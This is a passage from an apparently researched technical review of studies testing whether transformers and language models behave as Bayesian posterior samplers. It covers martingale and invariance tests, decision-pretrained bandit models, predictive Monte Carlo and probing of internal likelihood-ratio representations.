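| 0.9 | 6% | 84.3% | 11.4% | 0.748 |
| 1 | 0% | 87.9% | 8.8% | 0.750 |

The models' decisions change with the objective. This is stronger evidence than comparing two separately designed rewards, because only γ differs between the rows. But checking for violations required the exact optimal values, which are unavailable in most real tasks. Shaping avoids this problem because it meets the condition whatever the optimal values are.

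### The same task in words

Wu and colleagues repeated the main comparison with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model. The prompt described the targets, tools and probabilities in words, and the model answered with a single symbol for its next action. For this comparison, the team measured the average distance between the model's action probabilities and slightly randomised versions of the optimal policy and the knowledge-gradient rule. After fine-tuning on the final reward, the model was closer to the optimal policy (0.131) than to the knowledge-gradient rule (0.191). After fine-tuning on step rewards, it was closer to the knowledge-gradient rule (0.114) than to the optimal policy (0.268).

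The same ordering held when the team reworded the prompts in ways absent from training. When they attached the tool descriptions to the wrong tools, every distance rose to about 0.7, so the models were relying on what the descriptions meant. The fit to the optimal policy is looser than in the symbolic task, where the distance was 0.043. A planner that looks only two calls ahead fits the final-reward model almost as well as the optimal policy does (0.155). The test covers decisions and rewards but not the posterior. The prompt also supplied every probability, which an agent working with unfamiliar tools would have to learn.

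## Testing whether a trained model behaves as a Bayesian

An ideal Decision-Pretrained Transformer does posterior sampling, but low regret does not show that a trained one does. Comparing a model's posterior with the exact one, as in the tool-selection task, is possible only when the exact posterior is available. Two other tests work without knowing the model's prior, because they check conditions that any Bayesian meets, whatever its prior.

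### Two conditions that hold for every prior

In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen and colleagues count a model M as a posterior sampler if some prior over tasks τ and some fixed decision rule K reproduce its action probabilities after every history h:

M(a | h) = Σ_τ p(τ | h) K(a | τ).

For Thompson sampling, K always picks the best arm of task τ. The definition concerns only behaviour, so a network can satisfy it without computing a posterior internally.

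One consequence of behaving as a Bayesian is sufficient-statistic invariance, which means that the model has the same action probabilities after any two histories with the same sufficient statistic. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the history that contains everything relevant to the posterior. In the two-arm bandit, a success on arm 1 and a failure on arm 2 are equally strong evidence for task A, so a Thompson sampler plays arm 1 with probability 0.8 after either result. When the arms are unrelated and give rewards of 0 or 1, the statistic is each arm's number of pulls and successes, so the order of the pulls doesn't matter.

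The other consequence is the martingale property, which says that a Bayesian's beliefs do not change on average when it conditions on data drawn from its own predictions. For example, suppose the probability of task A is 0.8 after one success on arm 1, and a second pull is simulated from the model's predictions. The pull succeeds with probability 0.68, which raises the probability of task A to 0.941, and otherwise fails, which lowers it to 0.5, so the average stays at 0.8. A model that moved to 0.97 instead of 0.941 would average 0.82, so its confidence in task A would rise on average without any new evidence.

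Passing both tests is weak evidence, however. A model that always gives each arm probability 0.5 passes them perfectly and never learns anything.

### Language models and their own imagined data

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) introduced the martingale test for language models. The paper illustrates the test with a drug trial that has results for 50 of 100 patients. A company asks a language model to generate the missing patients and then judges the drug on the completed data. If the generated patients shift the model's predictions on average, the model has added apparent evidence that did not come from the 50 real patients.

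Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. The models continued sequences of coin flips, normally distributed numbers or short patient records written in words. They then compared statistics of these continuations with 95% intervals from a standard Bayesian model.

After 50 coin flips, most models stayed within the intervals for continuations of 25 flips, though GPT-4 mostly did not. Models left the intervals more often for continuations of 100 flips. On normally distributed data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient records. As the number of observed flips grew, uncertainty shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than it would for a Bayesian.

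Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They put less weight on long continuations because a model with a 1% chance per step of losing track of the task has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps. Losing track would make the model fail the test without showing how it learns from examples.

Later work finds that some violations of Bayesian behaviour are brief. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context. Its average answer probabilities drifted for about five answers and then stabilised. *Position* (2025) reports a similar pattern in prior-fitted networks, which are transformers trained on synthetic datasets to make Bayesian predictions. The networks' predictions narrowed slightly over the first few self-generated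 steps and then settled.

Stable averages do not show that a language model is reasoning about the question, as Kim and colleagues partly recognise when they call stability necessary but not sufficient. For example, a rule that produces each new answer by copying a random earlier one satisfies the martingale property exactly.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, propose measuring the cost of a violation instead of only testing for one. Let b be the Bayesian prediction, q_g the model's prediction when the examples come in order g, and q̄ its average over orders. Then

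average of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J,

where J is never negative and equals the extra log loss from using a single order. After 256 coin flips, the predictions of Qwen2.5-7B were 0.020 bits from the Bayesian ones, and those of the 14B model 0.011 bits. (A bit is log loss with logarithms to base 2, and the team mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the predictions before scoring them.)

These figures are small but not negligible. A good estimate from 256 flips is on average only about 0.003 bits from the coin's true bias, so the 7B model's 0.020-bit departure from the Bayesian is about seven times the Bayesian's own error. By another of the paper's inequalities, a departure of that size also allows typical differences of up to 0.17 in total variation distance between the model's predictions after two orderings of the same flips.

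### Testing decision-pretrained models

Language models weren't trained specifically on coin flips or bandits, so their failures are weak evidence about models that were. Chen and colleagues tested small four-layer transformers on three kinds of bandit that the models had been trained on. Two of the bandits had five arms each, with normally distributed rewards in one and rewards of 0 or 1 in the other. The third was a linear bandit with ten arms and two features.

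The Decision-Pretrained Transformer predicts actions but not rewards, so it cannot generate the imagined histories that the martingale test needs. The team therefore added a reward head, an extra output for predicting rewards, in two variants:

- DPT′ learns to predict the best arm and that arm's reward.
- GDPT learns to predict the next action and reward in histories recorded by Thompson sampling.

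For the invariance test, the researchers drew 5,000 tasks with one history each and altered every history by sorting or replacement, neither of which changes its sufficient statistic. Sorting puts the pulls in ascending order of reward. Replacement, used only where rewards are continuous, gives each pull its arm's average reward plus random noise that cancels out within the arm. The researchers then tested whether the average change in the action probabilities was zero.

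All three models failed every invariance test in all three bandits and at every history length, whether the history came from another rule or from the model itself. In the martingale test, the team extended a fixed starting history 5,000 times with the model's own predictions. DPT′ failed in every setting, and GDPT in all but two, both in the bandit with rewards of 0 or 1.

In the bandit with normal rewards, GDPT's regret nevertheless stayed close to Thompson sampling's, although its action probabilities differed.

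Chen and colleagues also checked whether sensitivity to order explains the failures. For the bandit with normal rewards, they removed the position information, let every position attend to every other, put the pulls in a standard order and averaged the network's internal states. These changes guaranteed that sorting had no effect, but the original model and DPT′ still failed every replacement test, and DPT′ also failed every martingale test, as before. A network can ignore order and still respond to features of the rewards other than their sum, such as their spread.

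### How large the deviations are

With 5,000 pairs, a test can detect very small changes, and the paper reports p-values without effect sizes. The test's formula allows a standardised effect to be recovered. The test statistic is

T² = N × D²,

where N is the number of pairs and D is the average change in the action probabilities, measured in standard deviations of that change. (For several arms, D also accounts for correlations between them.) If the true average change is zero, T² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are arms. For sorted histories of 50 pulls with normal rewards, recorded by another rule, the p-value of 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹² corresponds to a T² of about 525 and a D of 0.32.

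The table gives the range of D for the original model, calculated in this way from the published p-values.

| Bandit | Sorting | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Five arms, normal rewards | 0.32 to 0.51 | 0.46 to above 0.53 |
| Five arms, rewards of 0 or 1 | 0.27 to 0.44 | not used |
| Ten arms, linear | 0.14 to 0.30 | 0.08 to 0.22 |

With five arms, a D of 0.044 would be enough for rejection, so most of these effects are well above the detection limit. They are systematic but may be small in practice, and the p-values don't show how large they are. For example, a standardised shift of 0.32 is an average change of 0.006 in an arm's probability if the changes have a standard deviation of 0.02, but 0.06 if the standard deviation is 0.2.

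The altered histories are also unlike anything in training. If the recorder ignores the rewards and no two rewards are equal, every order of 50 pulls is equally likely, so the chance of a fully sorted history is about 1 in 3 × 10⁶⁴. The noise used in replacement is uniform between −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.58, compared with 0.30 for the real rewards. Neither change would affect an exact posterior sampler. But training hardly constrains a network on such histories, so failures on them are weak evidence about its behaviour on ordinary ones.

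This limitation comes from testing the average change. When the order of a history is already random, shuffling it produces equally typical histories, so the changes in probability average to zero even if each one is large. Chen and colleagues therefore had to use alterations that make the histories atypical. Measuring the average size of the change would avoid the problem. Wu and colleagues did this for their tool-selection models and found that reordering the evidence changed the action probabilities by only 0.014 to 0.016 in total variation distance.

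The invariance test also assumes a particular model of rewards. A Bayesian who was unsure of the noise level could reasonably respond to a wider spread of rewards, and one who thought payoffs might drift could respond to their order. Chen and colleagues argue that DPT′ and GDPT meet the assumption by construction because their reward heads output normal distributions, but the form of the predicted distribution does not determine how the network updates it. The test therefore rules out the Bayesian sampler suited to these bandits, but not every possible Bayesian.

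### Would an ideal model pass the martingale test?

The martingale property applies only if the imagined rewards come from the model's own beliefs about the arm it has drawn. DPT′ does not meet this condition because it learns only the rewards of best arms. In the earlier bandit, arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.5 in every task, while arm 2 gives one with probability 0.9 in 40% of tasks and 0.4 in the rest. With no history, the ideal DPT′ assigns arm 2 a probability of 0.4 of being the best arm.

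If the model draws arm 2, a success raises the probability that arm 2 is best from 0.4 to 0.6, and a failure lowers it to 0.1. Across all tasks, arm 2 succeeds with probability 0.6, which would keep the average at 0.4. But in training tasks where arm 2 is the label, it succeeds with probability 0.9. If the reward head takes the drawn arm into account, it simulates a success with probability 0.9, and the average rises to 0.55. The model draws arm 1 in the other 60% of cases, which leaves the probability unchanged, so the overall average rises from 0.40 to 0.46 after one simulated round. Over many rounds it approaches 1, because the simulated rewards for arm 2 always follow the success rate of a best arm.

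Even a perfectly trained DPT′ can therefore fail the martingale test, so failing it is not evidence against approximate posterior sampling. The same is true of the order-invariant version.

GDPT is a fairer test, since it learns the rewards of all the arms that Thompson sampling pulls. But Chen and colleagues do not state whether its reward head receives the sampled action. If it does not, and both outputs come from the same internal state, the probability of each imagined reward is averaged over the arms the model might have drawn. In the two-arm bandit after one success on arm 1, the imagined reward would then be 1 with probability 0.608, Thompson sampling's overall success rate, whichever arm the model drew. After one imagined round, the probability of arm 1 would fall from 0.80 to 0.75 on average, even though every prediction was ideal for its training target.

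The teacher's prior may cause a further mismatch. In the bandit with normal rewards, the true mean payoffs are uniform between 0 and 1, whereas Thompson sampling for such rewards usually assumes a normal prior. An ideal GDPT would then copy actions based on the normal prior but draw rewards based on the uniform one.

In the bandit with rewards of 0 or 1, where the teacher can easily use the correct uniform prior, GDPT's standardised shifts after 50 real rounds are only 0.04 to 0.07. Many of its shifts after longer histories exceed 0.5. The teacher's prior is unlikely to explain those, because a prior matters less as data accumulate. However, all the tests of a given length in one bandit and mode start from a single history, so they don't show how common such shifts are.

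### Recovering the posterior from imagined data

A model's continuations can also reveal its implicit beliefs about the task. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) estimate these beliefs using predictive Monte Carlo. As in the table completion of Zhang and colleagues, the model generates many long continuations of a prompt. Aswadi, Ma and Wei then estimate the task from each completed sequence, for example by the share of ones in a series of coin flips. The distribution of these estimates approximates the model's posterior, or its prior if the prompt is empty.

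A transformer was trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases and then given 5 ones and 27 zeros. The distribution recovered from it closely matched the exact posterior, and with an empty prompt the recovered distribution was the uniform prior. Comparing distributions is a more demanding check than comparing average predictions, because different posteriors can have the same mean, as with the fair coin and the stuck coin.

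The team then trained models on finite pools of tasks in three settings: regression, draws from an urn, and Markov chains. With small pools, the recovered prior matched the pool. As the pools grew, the recovered posterior moved towards the posterior under the broader distribution, as in the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues. In the urn setting, this shift appeared in the recovered posterior but not in the model's predictions at the prompt length tested.

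In regression with a pool of 32 tasks, the model first resembled a Bayesian with the broad prior and later moved towards one whose prior covered only the pool. This supports the possibility, raised by Yan and colleagues' results, that behaviour consistent with a broad prior can be temporary. But Raventós and colleagues found that further training favoured the broad prior at a threshold of more than 16,000 tasks, far more than the 32 used here.

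The method fails when the imagined data do not define a stable belief. On regression tasks outside a pool of eight, the recovered distribution matched neither the pool's posterior nor the broad one. Aswadi and colleagues cannot tell whether the model had some third belief or whether its continuations violated the conditions needed for the method's results to be meaningful. They did not test those conditions, which include weaker versions of the martingale property, because existing tests require too many samples. When the recovered distribution agrees with a known posterior, the agreement is sufficient evidence without those tests.

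A model that fails an exact test can still have usable uncertainty estimates. Aswadi and colleagues cite work on TabPFN, a transformer that predicts entries in data tables. TabPFN violates even a relaxed martingale condition, yet intervals built from its continuations contain the true values about as often as they should.

### Likelihood ratios inside a small transformer

In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) looked for a sufficient statistic inside the network, which predictive Monte Carlo treats as a black box. They trained two-layer transformers to decide which of two normal distributions had produced a new point x, given labelled examples from both. With equal priors, the best decision depends only on the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of x's probability densities under the two distributions.

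In one task, the distributions have different means, and the ratio depends on where x lies along the line between them. In the other, both means are zero but the standard deviations, σ_0 and σ_1, differ. For a point with d coordinates, the ratio is then

(‖x‖² / 2)(1/σ_0² − 1/σ_1²) − d log(σ_1/σ_0),

so the squared length of x is sufficient.

On the second task, the model was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 84.0% for a classifier given the true standard deviations. Its output ranked the points almost exactly as the log-likelihood ratio did (rank correlation 0.98). The linear correlation was only 0.60 because the output levelled off for extreme points. This levelling off may be correct, since an ideal Bayesian would also be more cautious than a classifier that knows the parameters. Comparing the output with the Bayesian prediction given only the examples would show whether it is.

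On the task with different means, the network's accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 84.6% for the classifier given the true parameters. Part of that gap is unavoidable because the network had to estimate the means from examples. When the distributions lay much farther from the origin than in training, the correlation with the true ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.57. This suggests the network had learned an approximation suited to its training range.

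Removing position information left accuracy on this task essentially unchanged, at 78.2%. Chaudhry and Gadkari take this to confirm that the model treats its examples as a set. The result shows that a network can do the task without position information, but not that the original network ignores order.

The two tasks also differed in where the decision appeared. When the means differed, the team could partly read the decision from the first layer, but when the spreads differed, it appeared only in the last. Chaudhry and Gadkari suggest that the first layer contributes directly to the decision in the task with different means, and computes intermediate quantities, such as squared lengths, in the task with different spreads. This evidence is correlational, because they did not change the internal states to see whether the decisions changed too.

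### Predicting a model's mistakes

Another way to test a Bayesian account is to calculate the errors an exact Bayesian would make in an unfamiliar situation and check whether the network makes them too. Feder and Urbanke (2026) did this in *Learning Source Structure* with sequences of 64 symbols. Each symbol stands for a pair of values, and each value follows its own Markov chain. A Bayesian with this prior can learn two small tables of transition probabilities instead of one large one.

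In one test, Feder and Urbanke scrambled the assignment of symbols to pairs of values without giving the new assignment to either predictor, the exact Bayesian or the transformer. The two values then no longer follow independent chains, but a Bayesian with the training prior keeps fitting independent chains. They calculated that in the harder setting this would leave it with a permanent extra loss of 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the measured extra loss was 2.299 bits for the exact Bayesian and 2.309 for a two-layer transformer.

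Another test changed the transition probabilities partway through a sequence, which never happened in training. The theory predicted that changing both tables would add 0.345 bits of loss, twice as much as changing one. The transformer's extra loss was 0.350 bits.

These results are stronger evidence of Bayesian behavior than a good score on familiar data, because many predictors could score well there without making the same mistakes as a Bayesian predictor elsewhere. They also show that a network can stay close to the Bayesian answer outside its training distribution, which the decision models did not do when given altered histories. The kind of alteration may explain the difference, since a scrambled sequence still has regularities of the sort the network uses, while a history sorted by reward has an overall pattern that almost never appears in training.

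How closely a model matches the exact Bayesian predictor also depends on its size and training. When the assignment of symbols to pairs was hidden and changed with every sequence, two-layer models had an extra loss of 0.134 to 0.143 bits after 1,024 symbols, relative to a predictor that knew the true probabilities. The extra loss was 0.124 bits for a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs and 0.038 bits for the exact Bayesian predictor. Eight-layer models trained on four times as many sequences reached 0.040 bits. The smaller models had therefore not yet learned to use the hidden structure, even though they had the same training objective as the larger ones.
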